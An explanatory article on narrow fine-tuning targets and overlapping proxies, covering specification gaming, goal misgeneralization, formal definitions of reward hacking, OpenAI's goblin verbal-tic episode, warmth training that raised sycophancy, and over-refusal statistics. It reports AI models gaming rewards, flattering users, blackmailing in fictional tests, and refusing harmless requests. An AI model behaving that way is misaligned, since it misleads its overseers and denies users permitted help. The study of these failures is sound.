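# Narrow training targets for learned systems and the failures caused by overlapping proxies

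## What it means for a training target to be narrow

A training target is the change that a developer wants a round of training to make in a machine-learning model. The target is narrow when the developer wants that change in only one kind of situation and wants the rest of the model's behaviour to stay the same. For example, a company may want its chat assistant to stop falling for one particular trick or to stop answering one class of question, but training often changes other behaviour too.

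A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts these numbers until the model predicts ordinary documents well. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. When using examples, the developer supplies prompts and the desired replies, and training makes those replies more probable. When using rewards, which is called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule or a second model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

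The layout of a conversation also matters. A chat model reads each conversation in a fixed format, the chat template, whose markers separate the user's words from the model's. A developer can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the conversation. The fixed text before every user message, including any system prompt, is called the prefix. The prefix used in training can differ from the one used in deployment. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes generating replies under an added system prompt and then deleting that prompt before training on the replies.

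### The wish, the proxy and what the model learns

In a hypothetical case, a firm wants its general-purpose assistant to decline legal questions. Its engineers collect two thousand legal questions, write a polite refusal to each, and fine-tune the model on the pairs.

The firm wants a target behaviour (declining) within an intended scope, meaning the set of inputs or circumstances in which it wants that behaviour (legal questions). The two thousand pairs are a proxy, the measurable signal that stands in for the target behaviour during training. A reward or a set of labels can also be a proxy. The behaviour that the model actually learns is separate from the contexts in which that behaviour appears.

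*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. The paper's definition of a goal depends on the environment, so one model can have different revealed objectives in training and elsewhere. This is why we need to distinguish the learned behaviour from the contexts in which it occurs.

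The firm could end up with any of these models, or with a mixture of the last two:

| Outcome | Legal questions | Medical questions | Manner of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines legal questions only | Declines | Answers as before | As before |
| Fails to decline them | Answers | Answers as before | As before |
| Also declines medical questions | Declines | Declines | As before |
| Changes in some other way | Declines | Answers | Curt |

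A model sometimes simply fails to learn the behaviour it is trained on. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to take an unethical shortcut, then tested it in very similar situations. Its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

The medical refusals would be the right behaviour in another context. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports roughly the opposite problem, in which removing a model's refusals on one topic also made it refuse less often on unrelated ones such as cybersecurity. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five openly available models on legal questions with sycophantic answers. The models then flattered users in other fields, including finance and sports, about as often as they did in law.

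Curtness is a different sort of surprise, because nobody asked for it. Perhaps the refusals in the training set were short, and the model learned to be brief as well as to refuse. Or perhaps the model associates refusing with a colder character. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can tie two behaviours to one character, so that later fine-tuning on one brings out the other. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give an example very close to the firm's. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person. They present this as a risk and report no measurement of it. Researchers have measured a related but more alarming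 effect, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

### Off-target change and specificity

Research on model editing, which makes small corrections to a trained model's outputs, offers more exact terms. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. In one example, an edit updates a model to say that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister. Its scope includes rewordings of the question and a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the office. A successful edit corrects every answer within its scope and changes no others. The difficult inputs are those near the edge of the scope. For example, an edit about what type of vessel the USS Lawrence was should not affect the answer to the same question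 about the USS Sumner, although the two questions look almost identical.

Let *S* be the intended scope, and let p₀(y | x) and p₁(y | x) be the probabilities that the model gives reply y to input x before and after training. Off-target change in behaviour is any difference between p₀ and p₁ when x lies outside *S*, or any difference inside *S* that the target behaviour does not require. If a model is trained to decline legal questions, a refusal to discuss a rash is off-target because rashes are not a legal matter. A rude refusal to discuss a lease is also off-target, because the model can decline without being rude.

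Specificity is the degree to which training changes the target behaviour within its scope and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that anything that stops a model from learning, such as a learning rate of zero, also stops the side effects. (The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters.) A report of few side effects therefore means little without a measure of how well the model learned the target.

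"Domain" is easy to confuse with scope. Mukherjee and colleagues call a field out-of-domain if the training set contains no examples from it, but scope depends on what the developer wants. If the firm's two thousand questions include nothing on immigration, immigration law is out-of-domain but still within scope.

Scope can also be vague. For example, it may be unclear whether a question about tax on a gift from an aunt, or a novelist's question about how cross-examination works, counts as a legal question. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous, so they define it with examples of inputs inside and outside it. Until the firm does the same, nobody can judge whether refusing to answer the novelist was a success or an error.

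### Gaming, misgeneralization and forgetting

Specification gaming is one of several older terms for related problems. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down. The firm would have the same problem if it rewarded every reply containing the words "please consult a solicitor" and the model learned to add the phrase and then answer the question in full. The fault here is in the reward, and the damage may be limited to legal questions. Off-target change can occur even when the reward has no such loophole.

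Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and that trained alongside an expert which knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and kept incurring penalties. It had learned to follow its partner, which during training had meant visiting the spheres in the correct order. The firm's medical refusals could be a case of this, if the model has in effect learned to decline whatever a licensed professional ought to handle. Curtness could hardly be one, since it involves no rival goal. Goal misgeneralization is also judged against the intended goal, rather than against the model's earlier behaviour as off-target change is, so the term also applies to an agent trained from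 scratch.

Sorting real cases is harder than defining the categories. OpenAI fine-tuned its InstructGPT model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues first suggest goal misgeneralization: most of the training questions were probably innocent, so "be informative" fitted them as well as the intended goal did. But the people rating the answers were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was wrong. One InstructGPT researcher could only guess that the rewards on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

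*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline on past tasks after training on new data, and attributes it to updates that overwrite the parameters those tasks relied on. An assistant that declines to explain what a beta blocker does, but still could, has not forgotten anything. Refusal of this kind and forgetting are both off-target changes, but they call for different repairs. The two can be hard to distinguish. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a finding by Kotha and colleagues that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces, without erasing the skill. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a learned behaviour appearing where it does not belong.

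### Where the examples stop

The firm's two thousand pairs show the model that it should decline legal questions, but not which questions it should still answer. Every pair fits "decline legal questions", "decline questions for professionals" and "decline everything" equally well. This is an example of proxy overlap, where the proxy also fits behaviour or contexts outside the target. (The term also covers several proxies that share the same errors, as when a firm checks its refusals with a scoring model trained on those same refusals.) More generally, Shah and colleagues explain that two settings of a model's parameters can perform equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others.

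They also showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of the unknowns in an expression and then computes the answer. Each expression had exactly two unknowns. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" It had been instructed to give the value once it knew all the variables, but no dialogue showed a case where it should ask nothing. Gopher was learning from its prompt, without any change to its parameters, but its examples had the same gap.

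In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models on examples that fit two different motives. The models chose crews for fictional trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or for maximum profit. They first read documents describing dispatchers of one type or the other, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same crew. On test cases where the motives led to different crews, the model GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after reading the charter documents, and chose for profit 92% of the time after reading the profit documents. Because the fine-tuning examples were the same, this difference came from the earlier training.

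The researchers then replaced just 164 examples, 2% of the set, with ones favouring the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. At least in a made-up task, a few examples where the motives conflict can evidently outweigh a great many where they agree. The form of training also mattered. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reward training on the same task without written reasoning.

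Could the firm simply train more gently? Mukherjee and colleagues tried the usual settings, such as the learning rate and the length of training. They compared how often a trait appeared in the field they trained on (p_in) with how often it appeared in another field (p_out), and found approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and α and β are constants for each pair of fields. When training updated all the model's layers, changing the settings mostly moved models along this line. Gentler training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less. The line is a tendency with exceptions. When the researchers used it to predict a model they had left out of the fit, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice, and restricting which layers they trained did change the slope for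 unsafe advice. Forgetting shows a similar trade-off: in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), simply lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short on the new task.

### When a developer wants breadth

The firm needs the model to generalize beyond its examples. Somebody will ask about maritime salvage, and the model should refuse even though no training question mentions ships. Models can also fail to generalize this far. Baines and colleagues described all seven of the charter's rules in the earlier documents, then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on five of them. The model followed the other two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents.

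Developers often want training to change behavior far beyond the situations it covers. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes resort to blackmail in fictional scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues first trained against close copies of those scenarios. The measured rate fell, but misalignment on separate automated audits did not, so the test became less informative while the problem largely remained. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well on the original test, using about 3 million tokens (word fragments) rather than roughly 85 million, and worked better on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training).

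Riché and colleagues argue that developers rarely want a method that limits all generalization. Their goal is to let a wanted trait spread while blocking the spread of an unwanted one that appears in the same data. Some targets, however, should stay narrow. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives the example of a model that produces realistic but wrong medical advice for testing medical students, where any spread to general dishonesty would be a defect.

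A firm that trains an assistant to refuse legal questions has to know why it wants the refusals. If a regulator has forbidden the firm to give legal advice, an assistant that also refuses medical questions is broken. If the firm was worried about liability for any professional advice, it defined the target too narrowly and should have asked for the medical refusals too.

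## When a proxy rewards more than the intended behaviour

Training on a proxy strengthens whatever raises the score, including things that tend to accompany the target behaviour. OpenAI published an unusually detailed example in April 2026, after its chat models had mentioned goblins far too often for several months.

### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, including "Nerdy", which added a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company also rewarded this personality during reinforcement learning, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

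The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

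GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains part of this gap, since a model told to be playful will probably produce more whimsical metaphors whatever its training rewarded.

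To find out whether training was also a cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that contained neither. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That figure measures how consistent the bias was, but not how large. It also doesn't show which features of the outputs raised their scores. Outputs with creature words may have been more playful in other ways too, and so deserved some of the extra reward, but training made creature words more probable either way.

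The reward could not directly explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute rates could still differ greatly, so the habit could spread to the rest of ChatGPT and remain concentrated in Nerdy. OpenAI concludes that the wider habit probably came from the Nerdy training. A comparison run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this more directly, but OpenAI does not describe one.

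Reused outputs made the problem worse. Developers often use replies that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of the highly rewarded replies contain a tic, the model trains on the tic directly, produces it more often, and supplies more examples of it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring but has little to do with what the conversation needs, so a word count alone can't identify one. Other traits can also pass through reused outputs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a habit of agreeing too readily passed from teacher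 models to a trained model through neutral preference data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

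### Two kinds of overlap

The reward favoured creature words, which merely accompanied the playful style that OpenAI wanted, and the habit of using them then spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Either failure could have happened without the other. People who chose Nerdy would still have seen too many mentions of goblins if the habit hadn't spread. Even with a reward that measured playfulness perfectly, people who never chose Nerdy might still have received jokes they didn't want.

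Both are cases of proxy overlap, and we can define them more exactly. Let T(x, y) be how well reply y to input x shows the target behaviour, and let P(x, y) be the score that the proxy gives it. The proxy overlaps with some extra feature *f*, such as a creature word, if replies that are equally good on the target score higher on average when they contain *f*:

E[P | T = t, *f* present] > E[P | T = t, *f* absent]

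OpenAI's audit comes close to this comparison. It held the task constant, though not the playfulness of the reply.

Overlap between contexts is the same gap that the firm's two thousand legal questions left. If two models behave identically on the training inputs, they earn the same reward, even if one keeps the target behaviour within its scope and the other shows it everywhere. Every input that earned the Nerdy reward contained the Nerdy prompt, so a model earned no extra reward for dropping the style when the prompt was absent.

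### Hackable and correlated proxies

How good does a proxy have to be before a developer can safely optimize it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a very strict answer. They compare policies, meaning rules for choosing actions (a language model is a policy for choosing text). Let J_T(π) be the average true reward of policy π and J_P(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

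J_P(π) > J_P(π′) but J_T(π) < J_T(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because no increase in the proxy can lower the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Slightly wrong weights are sometimes harmless. A proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (really worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

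Skalse and colleagues then prove that such safe simplifications are impossible when the robot can choose among all policies, including those that involve chance. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

Suppose the true reward and the proxy have the same best and worst policies. The robot can achieve any quality in between by following the best policy with some probability and the worst the rest of the time. If a third policy scores the same as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy on the true reward, but the same as a 40% mixture on the proxy, then a 50% mixture scores higher than the third policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy does not avoid the problem. If the robot is limited to a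 finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

This matters for narrow targets because a reward for one behaviour captures only part of the broader wish that everything else stay the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for broad human values, will always be hackable. But they warn against reading too much into this, and call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and the true reward disagree only about policies that training would never reach. In their example, an agent that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would score badly on the dishes and very well on human values. Hackability means that optimising the proxy could go wrong, but it isn't a measure of how likely that is.

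Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. They start from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its scores have a correlation of *r* > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

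J_T(π) < J_T(π_base)

The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it does this.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars behave like ordinary drivers, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely, while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. Total commuting time rose to about 25 times its level under the base policy.

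OpenAI's reward would be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition if it favoured goblins over a better style for even one pair of policies. The result is much less clearly reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which would require GPT-5.4 to be worse overall than the model OpenAI started from. A few stray goblins are unlikely to outweigh everything else that training improved. An unwanted off-target change can therefore fail to meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the definition depends only on overall performance.

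### How much of a higher score is real?

A simple example shows how overlap divides a gain between the target and the error. Suppose that P = T + E, where T is the quality of a reply on the target and E is the proxy's error. T and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance. If we pick replies with a score of *p*, their average quality is

E[T | P = p] = p × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = p/2

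So half of the excess score reflects the target and half comes from error. If we choose replies that score 2 points above average, they are only 1 point better, and the other point comes from whatever the proxy rewards by mistake.

Averaging several proxies can help. If *n* proxies each have an error of the same size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of the excess that belongs to the target is

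1 / (1 + (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

| Proxies averaged | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 54% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 56% |

Adding a second proxy with independent errors helps as much as halving the variance of the first proxy's error. When the errors correlate at 0.8, a second proxy adds only 3 percentage points, and adding more never raises the result above 56%, because the error they share doesn't average out.

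This example is more favourable than real training in that the target's share stays at half however high a score we select, so quality keeps rising. In the traffic simulation, the relationship between speed and commuting time reversed once the cars began doing things that human drivers hardly ever do. The normal distributions describe a steady increase in unwanted behaviour, but a collapse like the one on the on-ramps requires the relationship to change.

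### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers often train a reward model on pairs of replies that people have compared, and use its scores as the reward. Since one reward model can be wrong, a natural precaution is to train several and combine their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works, using models that are now old and small.

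Researchers pretrained five copies of a model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and the documents they were trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but they differed in which new replies they scored highest. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 replies, their choices differed more than half the time on both summarization and helpful dialogue.

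Disagreement of this kind is useful because some of the errors cancel. For summarization, the researchers started from a model already fine-tuned on annotated summaries. When a single large reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat an ordinary summary from that starting model 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it could share the errors of the models it was judging because it had learned from the same human preferences. Using a judge that hadn't seen those preferences, the researchers found that ensembles still helped but that reinforcement learning had produced more reward hacking than the first judge revealed.

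Combining reward models in an ensemble didn't cancel some of their errors at all. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, even with a full ensemble as the reward. Only about 8% of the replies in the human data were lists, and people had chosen them no more often than they rejected them. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer stretches of the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain a mistake.

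The researchers' explanation is that reward models disagree most about replies near the boundary between good and bad. Training can push replies far outside the human data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models' errors can therefore be fairly independent on ordinary replies but almost identical on lists, which a single value of ρ can't represent.

Length has remained a problem since then. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes it as part of the most common form of reward hacking. People tend to rate longer replies higher, and a reward model can represent length more easily than a subtle quality such as conciseness. If the same shortcut is easy for every reward model to learn, training another model won't remove the shortcut.

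### Training a model to be warm

Goblins are a harmless side effect, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) looked for a more serious one in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and the facts. Then they fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

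All five models made more mistakes. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to each task's original error rate. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. To measure sycophancy, they added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed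 an emotion.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether warmth was really the cause:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.
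- Three models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style did not show the same decline. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- Asking the original models to be warm in a system prompt produced a similar decline, but a smaller and less consistent one.

The cold models are the strongest evidence because they rule out that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same damage, but they don't settle how much of the damage comes from warmth. Training on cold, direct replies might itself make a model more accurate, hiding some of the harm caused by the conversations. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used controls trained on the same data and attributes much of the decline after training on these conversations to the shift in the data rather than to the warm rewriting. The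 same paper found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy also weakened factual recall and honesty about users' beliefs. So a trade-off between warmth and accuracy probably exists, but the 7.4 points may overstate it.

Findings on safety also conflict. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that fine-tuning for warmth makes models more vulnerable to adversarial attack, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in refusals on their test of harmful requests.

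### Would a more precise proxy have helped?

In the goblin case, a better reward would have solved only part of the problem. If the reward had scored playful replies equally with and without creatures, it would not have pushed the model towards goblins. But someone would have had to know about the goblins, raccoons and pigeons beforehand. Even a perfect measure of playfulness would not have addressed the spread of behaviour beyond the Nerdy prompt, because a reward for Nerdy replies, however precise, does not specify how the model should behave without that prompt.

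The warmth study is a harder test of the idea because its proxy was already quite precise about facts. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite replies so that they preserved all factual details and technical accuracy, added little length, avoided emojis, validated the user's feelings and read as if written to a trusted friend. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers also compared a random sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o generally followed its instructions, very few training examples contained false claims that weren't already in the original replies.

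The examples may have included too few cases where warmth and accuracy conflict. A warm reply to someone who is correct about the capital of France fits both "be kind and accurate" and "be kind and agree". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They consider it an open question whether either would work. In the fictional trading voyages of Baines and colleagues, replacing only 2% of the training examples with ones where two motives conflicted sharply changed the model's choices, which gives some reason for hope.

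Results from prompting also suggest that models can be kind to users without agreeing with them. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, compared a strictly factual system prompt with one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The combined prompt reduced sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra, and the models still acknowledged users' feelings at least as reliably as before. With the factual prompt, Gemini's sycophancy fell by a further 17.5 points, but its failures to acknowledge feelings rose by 40.9 points. The combined prompt was tuned by hand on the test's own scoring rules, so these figures show what is possible on that test and may not hold elsewhere. Training models to be both accurate and warm might also produce different results from prompting them to be.

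A more precise proxy therefore helps when the developer knows what else the current proxy rewards besides the target. For warmth, improving the proxy seems to require adding the missing examples where warmth conflicts with that other behaviour, rather than polishing each reply.

### The case for using imperfect proxies

Every practical proxy also rewards something other than the intended behaviour, so refusing to use imperfect proxies would mean giving up most training. Neth is mostly critical of proxies in the philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, but accepts that they let us make decisions when what we value is too complicated to measure.

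Whether maximizing a proxy does harm also depends on where we start. In one of Neth's examples, the true value of a situation is its happiness plus its beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the proxy measures only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a large loss if we began with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if we began with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

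Laidlaw and colleagues show that stopping short of the proxy's maximum can do better still. They trained policies on flawed proxies but subtracted a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the best version roughly halved commuting time compared with the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, training on the proxy alone gave a true reward of −599,000, against −72,600 for the base policy. Adding the best penalty raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 that came from training on the true reward itself. The researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method by checking the results against the true reward, which a developer usually doesn't have.

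Their theory offers some help with this. Let ΔP and ΔT be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, and let σ_P and σ_T be the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Then

ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from those of the base policy. The single proxy in the example with normal distributions has a correlation of *r* = 0.71 with its target. If training raises such a proxy by one standard deviation, the true reward must have risen too, as long as χ² is below 2. Beyond that the guarantee lapses, although the true reward may still be rising.

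*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is much less optimistic. It argues that nobody can predict the point at which optimizing a proxy starts to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimize. The inequality doesn't refute this, because it gives a cautious stopping point rather than the point where harm starts, and only to someone who knows *r*. A developer could estimate *r* by having people rate a sample of the starting model's replies, but this works only if the raters notice everything that matters, which can depend on chance. OpenAI, for example, added "goblin" to its check because one researcher had happened to see a few uses of the word.

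## Harmful material and harmless material that looks like it

Dangerous requests share most of their words with harmless ones, so a model that learns to refuse dangerous requests often refuses some harmless ones too. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a computer program. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 forum post titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process". The paper calls this over-refusal, meaning that a model declines to help although a safe and plausible answer exists.

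### How an innocent word comes to trigger refusal

Developers commonly teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. If the word "kill" appears in a hundred of those requests and in none of the harmless examples, a model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" fits the data as well as one that identifies who or what would be killed. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call this lexical overfitting. They thought it was probably why Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the training data.

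Ordinary phrases can also trigger refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". To test whether such phrases cause refusals, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely".

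The researchers tested these harmless rewrites on a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of them at first, and 71% after fine-tuning on the original harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions. With looser rewrites that dropped some of the objects and actions, the rate was 45%, so refusal weakened as the requests became less like the training data. When the researchers trained on harmful requests alone, the model refused 100% of the close rewrites and 96% of the loose ones, probably because it had learned to refuse nearly everything, almost regardless of the triggers.

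### When most refusals are mistakes

Even a model that rarely refuses harmless requests can make most of its refusals in error, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the model refuses 95% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 198 of its 293 refusals, or about 68%, are of harmless requests.

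In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *f* the share of harmless ones it refuses, then

share of refusals that are mistakes = (1 − π)*f* / ((1 − π)*f* + π*d*)

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
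|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 0.1% of requests are harmful | About 10 | 200 | 95% |
| 10% of requests are harmful | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| Model refuses 99% of harmful requests | 99 | 198 | 67% |
| Model refuses 50% of harmful requests | 50 | 198 | 80% |
| Model refuses 0.2% of harmless requests | 95 | 20 | 17% |
| Model refuses 5% of harmless requests | 95 | 495 | 84% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes the result, because only five are missed. The number of harmful requests that arrive and *f* both matter much more. A developer has little control over the first, so in practice the result depends on *f*, which has to fall below about 1% before most refusals are correct.

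These rates are invented, and benchmark results can't simply replace them. Over-refusal tests consist of prompts that look dangerous, whereas *f* is an average over all harmless requests, including those for recipes. If one harmless request in fifty resembled the prompts in XSTest, and a model refused 38% of those but no other harmless requests, *f* would be 0.76% and about 44% of refusals would be mistakes.

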